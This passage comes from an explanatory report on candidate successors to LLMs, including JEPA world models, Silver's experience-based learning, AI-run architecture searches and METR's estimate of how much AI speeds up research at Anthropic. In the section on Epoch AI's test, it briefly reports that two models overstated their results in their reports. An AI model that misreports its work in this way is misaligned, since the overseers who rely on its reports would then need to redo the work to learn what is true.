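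A backend with continual learning could be harder to fit into a coding agent, even if it read and wrote ordinary text. Present harnesses assume a stateless model, and a provider can serve thousands of customers with the same weights. If the weights changed as the backend worked, each customer might need a separate copy, or at least a separate set of corrections, to keep one company's private code from influencing another's results. Testing would also be harder, because an agent that passed its tests on Monday would be a slightly different system by Friday. To restore the agent's earlier behaviour, a team would need saved copies of the weights as well as the old files in version control.

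## World models and learning from experience as possible successors

A model that plans without words, or whose weights change as it works, would be harder to fit into existing coding agents than another LLM. Two of the best-funded candidates to succeed LLMs are of these kinds. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build world models. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience.

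### Predicting a representation

An agent with a world model can compare several actions before carrying out any of them. LeCun's design for learning such a model is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts a summary of the next video frame rather than every pixel, so it does not have to guess at details nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers called a representation. Another network, the predictor, computes the next representation from the current one and an action. In recent versions both networks are transformers, so a JEPA differs from an LLM mainly in what it learns to predict.

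LeCun is a co-author of a small version that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained with the penalty

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × R(Z)

Here z is the representation of the real next frame and ẑ is the predicted representation, so the first term is the squared distance between them. R measures how far a batch of representations, Z, departs from a bell-shaped spread that is equal in every direction, and λ, set to 0.1, is the weight on R.

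Without R, the model could reach zero prediction error without learning anything, because the encoder produces the targets that the predictor has to match. The encoder could turn every frame into a list of zeros, and the predictor could always answer with zeros. Researchers call this representation collapse. An LLM can't fail in this way because its target is a token already in the text. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a much larger model from Meta, guards against collapse differently. Its targets come from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, and training never adjusts that copy directly to make the targets easier to predict.

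A model can avoid collapse and still be useless for planning. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, ten times the position of a robot's arm and a tenth of the position of a block, and the task is to put the block in the right place. A plan that gets the arm exactly right but leaves the block 5 cm off ends 0.5 from the goal, as measured in the representation. A plan that places the block perfectly but leaves the arm 1 cm off ends 10 from the goal, so the planner chooses the wrong plan. Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026) found in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that this kind of mismatch can occur in practice. They improved planning by training distances between representations to follow distances that matter for the task, but this requires knowing objects' true positions during training. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) identifies a related failure, in which the representations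 stay varied but lose information about cause and effect.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Assran and colleagues first trained their encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding patches of each clip for the model to predict. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, with no labels to indicate the task or whether the robot had succeeded. To move an object, the system receives a picture of the goal and works as follows:

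1. The encoder turns the camera image and the goal image into representations.
2. A program draws 800 possible movements at random, and the predictor computes the representation that each would lead to.
3. The program keeps the movements that come closest to the goal, draws new ones near them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
4. The robot makes the chosen movement, of at most about 13 cm, takes a new picture and starts again.

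They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The table compares it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
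| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Planning each movement took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos, a model that generates video. With Cosmos, the robot failed every pick-and-place attempt. Each attempt allows 18 movements, which take about five minutes to plan with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

These are good results for so little robot data, but the researchers helped the robot. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Longer plans are difficult because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, and because errors build up when the predictor works from its own earlier predictions. LeCun objects to LLMs because of the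 same buildup of errors. The remedy is similar too: the robot looks again after every movement, much as a coding agent runs the tests after an edit.

### AMI Labs since its launch

AMI Labs has announced research results but no general product. In September its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. French Tech Journal reports that AMI Labs' robot planner succeeded in 70% of pick-and-place tasks without extra training data. V-JEPA 2 averaged 72.5% on its two pick-and-place tasks in 2025, so this is not clearly an advance, though the new tasks may have been harder. The company has also developed H-JEPA, which plans at several levels of abstraction. In principle, a higher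 level could choose "grasp the cup" as an intermediate goal, so nobody would have to supply a picture of that goal.

University groups around LeCun have published more detail. LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and can be trained on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times as fast as a rival built on a large pretrained image encoder. It beat that rival in two of four simulated environments but did worse in the simplest one. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but not reliably when an object changed colour, which suggests that it had learned some physics. In October, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reported larger gains over earlier JEPAs. Success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact between objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

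A JEPA does not automatically learn continually either. LeWorldModel's weights stay fixed while it plans, as an LLM's do while it generates text. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes work by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues on a world model that adjusts during planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

### Sutton, Silver and AlphaZero

Silver and his former doctoral supervisor, Richard Sutton, object that LLMs start by imitating what people have written. They want systems that learn by acting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that learning and having a goal are central to any mind, and that nobody used to say "continual learning" because all learning is continual. He thinks LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks synthetic training data is a big mistake, because the world is far more complex than any simulator and an agent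 must keep correcting its approximations. His company, Oak Lab, aims to build a trillion-weight system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind presented in 2017, is the main precedent. It began with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. The network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used those estimates to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero played games against itself in this way, and training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the final results. A better network improved the search, which produced better games to learn from. The same algorithm beat specialised programs at several games, including the chess program Stockfish, without training on any human games.

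Board games suit this method unusually well. The rules provide a perfect simulator, and even random play sometimes produces a winner, so the system has something to learn from at the start. In programming, random attempts are much less likely to succeed. Suppose a task needs a program of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, and only one sequence passes the tests. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and trying a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. An LLM has already learned from human code, so some of its first attempts pass and reinforcement learning can reward them. A system that started from nothing would need a long series of easier tasks leading up to real ones.

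Silver's own team relied on human examples for a harder game, StarCraft II. Its system, DeepMind's AlphaStar, first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved through play. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reports that three of the people who built AlphaStar with Silver have joined Ineffable as "cofounders". Ineffable intends to do without human examples. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a statement from one of its investors, describe a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no imitation. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reported in June that the company had arranged to rent Google's newest chips. Transformer noted in July that Ineffable had no product and probably wouldn't have one for quite some time.

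A system that learns from experience may also need a great deal of it. Transformer points out that Waymo's self-driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while its own reporter qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours.

### Other departures

Several other researchers have left the leading laboratories to look for new designs. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by January, according to Fortune (2026). Jerry Tworek, who had led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, started Core Automation. Yuan Cao left DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs, which combines LLMs with explicit symbolic reasoning. Cao thinks an LLM cannot invent truly new concepts alone, and compares it to a net that always has small holes, however densely it is woven. In an early demonstration,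 his company's system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor, neither of whom is an engineer, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and thought its proposal looked similar.

These departures suggest that capable people doubt LLMs will be enough, but not every new laboratory has abandoned LLMs. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI staff, made the one that Cognition turned into SWE-2 Flash. Established companies are hedging too. OpenAI, for example, has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original transformer paper, to study new architectures.

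### Replacing an LLM or working beside one

Neither approach can do software engineering today. No JEPA appears to have a published score on SWE-bench or FrontierCode, and Ineffable has no system to test. When Silver announced his company, he listed code among the kinds of AI that were "in good hands" without him.

A world model would probably be less useful to a coding agent than to a robot. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, so it needs to predict the fall. A coding agent can usually make a change, run the program and restore the old version if something breaks, and running the program shows what it does more accurately than any prediction. Prediction matters more when a trial is slow or irreversible, such as changing a live database or choosing a design that other teams will build on for years. AMI Labs hopes eventually to model cause and effect in abstract matters like these, but its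 published results involve physical objects.

A JEPA would also need a translator, because compilers and terminals haven't learned to interpret its output. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, notes that this output is a list of numbers that other software can't interpret unless it has learned to. Language models could do the translating, and researchers have already paired them with JEPAs. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with about eight billion weights, and the pair set records for models of that size on several tests of answering questions about video. They also suggest using language models to give robots goals in words instead of pictures. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) uses a JEPA to help train a robot model that takes instructions in language. The robot model picked up a banana in about half of ten attempts, no better than an established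 model, but unlike that model it tried again after a failed grasp.

So a JEPA would most likely work alongside an LLM in a coding agent, at least at first. LeCun's position is consistent with this. French Tech Journal reports that he expects LLMs to drive practical applications without reaching human-level reasoning, which is close to the first two premises of the placeholder argument. It also reports that he and Gary Marcus now say their criticisms were about a "pure LLM".

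Silver's superlearner is meant to replace the LLM entirely. But carrying out a request such as "let customers reset their passwords" requires knowing a lot about what people want and how websites work. A system that had never learned from human text would have to learn all of this by interacting with people, and until it did, it would need an LLM to interpret the request.

### Othello and the streets of New York

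A common reply to LeCun is that LLMs already form world models, because an accurate picture of the world helps them predict text. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this idea on Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's pieces. They trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a second, simple network that could accurately read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had a different colour, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This showed that the model was using the board it represented, which the accurate readings alone could not establish.

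A 2024 study of New York taxi routes was less encouraging. A transformer trained on turn-by-turn directions predicted them almost perfectly, but the publication Transformer reports that the map implied by its internal activity was full of nonsensical and physically impossible routes. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese article on world models, reports that the model gave sensible directions from one place to another but did badly when it had to make detours. It also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says it remains unclear what a world model needs to represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence.

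The two results are compatible. An Othello board has 64 squares, and nearly every legal move depends on the pieces around it, so a model that tracks the board predicts much better than one that doesn't. A city has thousands of streets, but a model can predict most ordinary journeys by learning common routes. Training on prediction seems to produce a patchy world model when shortcuts predict well enough, and an accurate one when they don't.

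Both experiments used small models trained on a single kind of data, so we can't judge how good the world models of late 2026 are from either. GPT-6 Astra's written rules for ARC-AGI-3 games are more relevant, because the model worked them out itself and used them in unfamiliar settings. But the New York result is still a useful warning that a coding agent may handle the usual path through a program well and have a poor picture of what happens when part of it fails.

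### Do experts think a new idea is necessary?

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about scaling alone, which is a narrower proposal than LLMs with additions. The survey also predates most of the progress from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Hassabis, who has seen more of that progress, put the chance that one or two big ideas are missing at only about 50%.

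His colleague Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, names new paradigms as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, AI that improves itself, and better coordination between agents. On that view, a new paradigm might come after general AI rather than be needed to reach it. Most of the prominent people in this debate, including LeCun, Sutton, Silver and the heads of the companies that sell LLMs, have money or careers that depend on the answer.

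### How long might a replacement take?

Scott Alexander's Lindy estimate, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, rests on the assumption that today is equally likely to be any point in the wait between two inventions. If T years have passed since the last invention, the next is more than t years away only if today falls within the first T/(T + t) of the wait. The chance of that is also T/(T + t). The table applies this formula to the landmarks on Alexander's list.

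| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 10% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 36 years |
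| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |

Alexander chooses a row by asking where critics think LLMs went wrong. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects LLMs, so Alexander counts from 2017. But LeCun's own models use transformers, and he wants to change the training target. A change of that size might belong with the more recent landmarks, which would make the expected wait much shorter. The recent rows may also be included partly because they are recent, since chain of thought might look like a minor refinement in 2060.

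It also often takes years to recognise an invention as a landmark. Few people in 2017 would have seen the transformer as one. If JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022, turns out to be the successor to LLMs, then the successor has already been invented and only has to overtake them.

That second wait could be long, since five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that most of this time went into scaling up, and that existing data centres would make this much quicker. This is a fair point about chips but not about data. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as GPT-3 did, they would need far more video of people doing ordinary things, which is scarcer than text. Some companies now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads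 while they cook and do laundry.

A delay of L years between invention and overtaking changes the chance of a replacement within t years to

(t − L)/(9 + t − L)

Over five years, that is 36% with no delay and 25% with a two-year delay. With a five-year delay, it is zero unless the invention already exists.

LLMs will also keep improving in the meantime. If their time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a rival that took 18 months to mature would have to compete with LLMs that could do tasks 32 times as long as today's. Alexander expects the leading laboratories to avoid risky new designs for as long as scaling LLMs still produces gains. A better design could therefore exist for years before anyone gave it enough computing power to show that it was better, and coding agents would still use LLMs until then.

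Roughly combining Hassabis's estimate with Alexander's gives about a 63% chance that a missing idea will no longer be an obstacle in three years. This assumes a 50% chance that no new idea is needed and, if one is needed, a 25% chance of finding it within three years (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25). Two missing ideas would probably take longer to find than one. But Alexander regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems can increasingly contribute to the search.

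## AI systems that search for new algorithms and architectures

LLM-based agents already design and test new neural networks. Their results partly test the research reading of premise 3, in which LLMs do the research that produces their successor. So far, the published searches have improved known designs but have not found a new kind of system, though most were restricted in ways that ruled one out.

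### ASI-ARCH

The first large search of this kind appeared in July 2025 under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Older automated searches chose from a menu of components that people had fixed in advance. In ASI-ARCH, LLMs (mainly OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1) wrote the code for each design themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, a later version of the paper, describe a loop with four steps:

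1. **Propose.** An LLM reads about earlier designs and relevant ideas from a library based on about 100 papers. It then explains a change and writes the code. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat an old idea or contain obvious faults.
2. **Train.** The system trains a small model with the new design and scores it. If the run crashes, a debugging agent gets the error log and tries again.
3. **Analyse.** Another LLM compares the result with those of closely related designs, to work out which change made the difference.
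4. **Update.** The result and the analysis go into a shared record. Each new design starts from one of the ten best so far.

A design's score is the average of its improvement in predicting text, its improvement on benchmarks, and an LLM judge's rating of qualities such as efficiency, elegance and novelty.

The search covered only linear attention, a family of mechanisms with fixed-size memories that Kimi K3 uses in most of its layers. The baseline was DeltaNet, which corrects its memory with the delta rule.

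| Stage | Size of each model | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million weights | About 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion weights | 5 | The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points |

The figure of 105 is less impressive than it sounds, because three quarters of the candidates beat DeltaNet in the first stage. Xu and colleagues found that the number of discoveries grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, but any search that beats a fixed baseline at a steady rate would show the same pattern.

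In the final test, the best design averaged 52.0% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Gated DeltaNet, which is meant to improve on DeltaNet, scored 50.5%, so differences of half a point may not mean much. On six benchmarks not used in the search, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.29 points on average. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly and needed at least 40% more memory, and the models were compared after training on equal amounts of text without equalizing computation.

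An LLM traced 49% of the ideas in the 105 successful designs to published papers, 45% to lessons from the system's own experiments and 7% to original thought. Original ideas were slightly more common in the designs outside this group. The classification is rough, but it fits the designs, which mostly combine familiar components such as gates and convolutions.

ASI-ARCH would also have been likely to miss a breakthrough. It automatically discarded any design whose prediction error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. This was a sensible precaution, because a faulty design can let the network see the tokens it is supposed to predict, which sharply lowers its error. But the rule would also have discarded a real advance of that size. The LLM judge scored designs out of ten and was instructed to treat the existing Gated DeltaNet as a ten, so no new design could score higher than Gated DeltaNet.

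### A single agent that got stuck

In an August 2026 case study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin gave one agent a less familiar problem. The agent had to improve a network that compares channels, each of which records how strongly one feature appears across the whole image. An ordinary vision transformer compares different parts of the image instead. Over about ten weeks, the agent tested roughly 100 changes one at a time, keeping those that beat the best design so far and reversing the rest.

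On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first successful change, which added a feedforward layer (a standard part of transformers), accounted for 79.5% of the gain. After 13 experiments progress almost stopped, and only six of the next 29 changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points.

The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and permission to make deeper changes. The share of its experiments that changed the network's code, rather than only its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. The agent started making progress again, but mostly by adapting ideas from the papers. Later, on the much larger ImageNet dataset, 18 experiments produced two small improvements. During that stage, the agent wrote in its notes that it needed a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation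 on its existing design.

Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this caution on the rule for keeping changes. Suppose the current design scores 95%, and a very different one scores 90% at first but would reach 97% after five refinements. The rule discards the new design after its first test. A successor to LLMs would probably start at the same disadvantage, since people have spent nine years refining the transformer. The study covers one run of one agent, so it can't show how much of the caution came from the rule and how much from the model, but a different rule would be easy to try.

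### A team of sixteen

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), Liu, An and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of stagnation. They set up 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra as researchers, each with a different scientific background, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering (a way of updating estimates as evidence arrives). Each copy kept private notes and could read a shared record of proposals and results.

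Experiments were too expensive to let everyone test every idea. After each researcher had taken one turn, the system chose the next according to the score

average reward + c × √(log(all proposals so far) / this researcher's proposals)

The first term raises the scores of researchers whose designs have improved on the team's best. The second raises the scores of those who have made few proposals, and c sets its weight. Suppose c is 0.1, one researcher has averaged 0.10 over eight proposals, and another has averaged 0.05 over two. Their scores are 0.154 and 0.157, so the second researcher gets the next turn despite a lower average. The full version also gives recent proposals more weight.

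The team tested 63 designs over 80 rounds, each with about 150 million weights. The best, Context-First DeltaNet, builds on Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human-made design that stores values in a table and looks them up by key. The new design adds a list of numbers for whatever the stored values have in common. If the values are 101, 104 and 99, this list can hold 100, and the table only has to store 1, 4 and −1. When new information arrives, the model updates the shared part first, then uses the table to correct the remaining error.

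Four of the AI researchers contributed to this design. One made the table update first, which improved text prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse. Another used that result to work out that the shared part should go first. In separate searches that left out either the scientific backgrounds or the private notes, the best design scored about half as high on the team's own measure. Each setup was tried in only one search, so luck may explain part of the difference.

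The new design's advantage shrank as the tests became more demanding. On the quick retrieval test that guided the search, it scored 50.0%, compared with 28.9% for Gated DeltaNet-2. On a fuller test, it scored 29.8% compared with 25.8% at the same model size, and 67.3% compared with 66.9% at 1.3 billion weights. It was still the best of four designs in every category at that size. All four were trained with equal computation, which makes the comparison fairer than ASI-ARCH's and the improvement real, though modest.

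Neither ASI-ARCH nor the team of sixteen could have produced a design outside linear attention. Liu and colleagues let their agents change only the component that stores and retrieves earlier text, and kept the rest of the network fixed. Their results therefore do not show whether LLMs can find a design outside the known families. The single agent had more freedom and still relied on published ideas, which is slightly better evidence of such a limit.

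### Small experiments and large models

A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed to train a language model at

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The table applies it to the two searches within linear attention.

| Search | One experiment | Largest final test |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Team of sixteen | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations | 7.8 × 10²⁰ |

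Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Even a run of 10²⁵ operations would be about 80 million times larger than one ASI-ARCH experiment and nearly 13,000 times larger than the biggest final test in either study.

The gain from many improvements depends on the scale of training, so a small-scale search can undervalue them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. University researchers testing it at the smaller scale would measure a 10% gain and might drop the idea. Davidson thinks this effect is probably only a small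 drag on AI-driven progress inside large companies, which can test their algorithms at large scale every few months.

Small tests can also favour methods that do harm at larger scale. When Safdar and Saadeldin's agent removed one technique for preventing overfitting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.46 points. The same change lowered accuracy by 0.60 points when the agent moved to a larger network and a dataset with 100 classes. MiniMax also found problems when it scaled up its hybrid models that had not appeared in smaller tests.

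### Inventing a method and judging a proposal

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by having two models look for a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached 51.5 and Claude Fable 5 would have reached 50.2.

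Both models also overstated their results in their reports. A laboratory that relied on such reports would have to repeat the work to find out which claims were true, which would use up much of the time the agents had saved.

Two newer models did better, although neither fully solved the task. Both already knew of the human method, so their results do not measure their ability to invent it. Any test of this kind stops being valid once the answer enters the training data, and no equally uncontaminated result exists for the strongest models of late 2026.

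In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The agents did all the engineering, so that was evidently not what held them back. Two projects are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may be hard on a different approach.

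*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well models choose what research to work on. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so the model may have done little better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported in a post that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two others scored close to chance.

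The models apparently did not improve on this test in those months, although they improved enormously at mathematics and programming. The test has weaknesses, since experts often disagree about proposals and safety research may require different judgement from architecture research. Kinniment and colleagues did find some progress over the past year on tasks that depend on judgement, though from a low starting point.

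Agents do far better when they can measure success. Anthropic regularly runs an internal test of how much each new model can speed up training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic also reported that Claude's success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Vague instructions alone therefore need not stop an agent from succeeding. But it can take years to find out whether a research direction is any good, much longer than a user needs to judge a program.

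### Two old problems in mathematics

The results of November 2026 seem to suggest the opposite. That month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, apart from one well-understood series, lie on a single line. One consequence is a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any point can differ from a standard estimate.

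The other result is in computer science, and the paper describes the AI's part in some detail. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A simple method sorts the links by cost and adds them in order, starting with the cheapest and skipping any that would close a loop. If the links between three towns cost 1, 2 and 3, it takes the first two and skips the third. But sorting m links takes a number of steps proportional to m log m, and computer scientists had long wanted a method whose steps grow only in proportion to m. Karger, Klein and Tarjan found one in 1995, but it relies on random choices, and no one had found one that works without them.

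On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one. They used GPT-6.2 Astra, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes their statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. They verified, simplified and clarified the work. Their account is good evidence because researchers rarely give away credit for solving a famous problem.

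Victor Taelin had called LLMs memorisation machines that were incapable of scientific discovery. Yuan Cao, more carefully, had said that they cannot invent truly new concepts alone. Taelin's claim is now false in its plain sense, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Even if the model only recombined known techniques, that doesn't separate LLMs from people, because mathematicians also build proofs from known results by accepted rules. Such recombination is evidently enough to solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

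Cao's claim is harder to settle because a new proof can use existing concepts, but some advances require a new concept, as when Alan Turing defined computation by describing an imaginary machine. Byrnes's doubt that an LLM could spend years building a field absent from its training data also remains, because people had already built the fields in which these problems were stated.

### Why a research direction is harder than a proof

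A mathematician trying to prove an old conjecture already knows the question and what would count as an answer. Other people or a computer program can check the proof line by line. A correct proof also stays correct, regardless of the size of a model or the supply of chips.

When answers can be checked reliably, making many attempts can be worthwhile even if most fail. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 5,000 attempts give it a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The checker rejects the wrong proofs, so they waste only computing time.

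Suppose one in 1,000 proposals for a new architecture is good, and a judge gives the right verdict 60% of the time on good and bad proposals alike. The judge will accept about 400 of them, and on average only one in 667 accepted proposals will be good. With a judge who is right 77% of the time, the figure is still only about one in 300. These percentages come from TASTE, where the task is to choose between two proposals, so this calculation is only an illustration. Human researchers, too, evidently need experiments as well as judgement to find new architectures.

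Those experiments take a lot of computing. ASI-ARCH's smallest ones took about six GPU-hours each, and results from small experiments can be misleading. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, their main evidence was that it translated between languages better than earlier systems, and nobody could have checked then whether it would write software nine years later.

Taelin's supporters had answered the charge of contradiction by saying that LLMs could generate many ideas and better testing would pick out the good ones. This approach works well for proofs and for faster training code, where testing is cheap and gives a clear answer, but less well for a new kind of AI system whose advantages appear only at a scale few organisations can afford.

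The difference also affects how laboratories train their models, so poor research judgement may not be an inherent limit of LLMs. Laboratories could perhaps train judgement on past research by having a model predict which of two old proposals led to better results, but the model would have to learn more than which ideas became famous.

Mathematics could also contribute directly to a successor. Merrill and Sabharwal proved what a transformer can compute when it writes intermediate steps. An agent that can solve hard problems in theoretical computer science could look for a design that provably does something transformers cannot do with the same amount of computation. People could check the proof before knowing whether the design is useful in practice, which would give them a better reason to pay for a large experiment.

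### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI agents with poor research judgement can still help a laboratory if people choose the directions and the agents do most of the work. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, measuring how much this has accelerated Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. The table compares the recent pace of improvement with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

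| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Index of Anthropic's own models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarises the assessment. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

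If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimates, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica notes.

The result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

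Anthropic made heavy redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. They cover the analysis of what might slow progress, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no clear bottleneck, but says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In a filing for its sale of shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and saw only the public version.

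Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, and says "We are not there yet". Even a system that did this might only produce a better LLM.

### Further along the same path, or away from it?

METR's estimate concerns how quickly Anthropic's LLMs gain on benchmarks. It says nothing about whether the research is getting closer to a different kind of system. The measurements that the laboratories themselves prefer suggest that they expect to go on building LLMs. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking the progress of frontier models by their perplexity, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports. Perplexity is

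e^(average penalty per token)

where the penalty is the −log p of pretraining. An average penalty of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, and the penalty has fallen over time at both companies.

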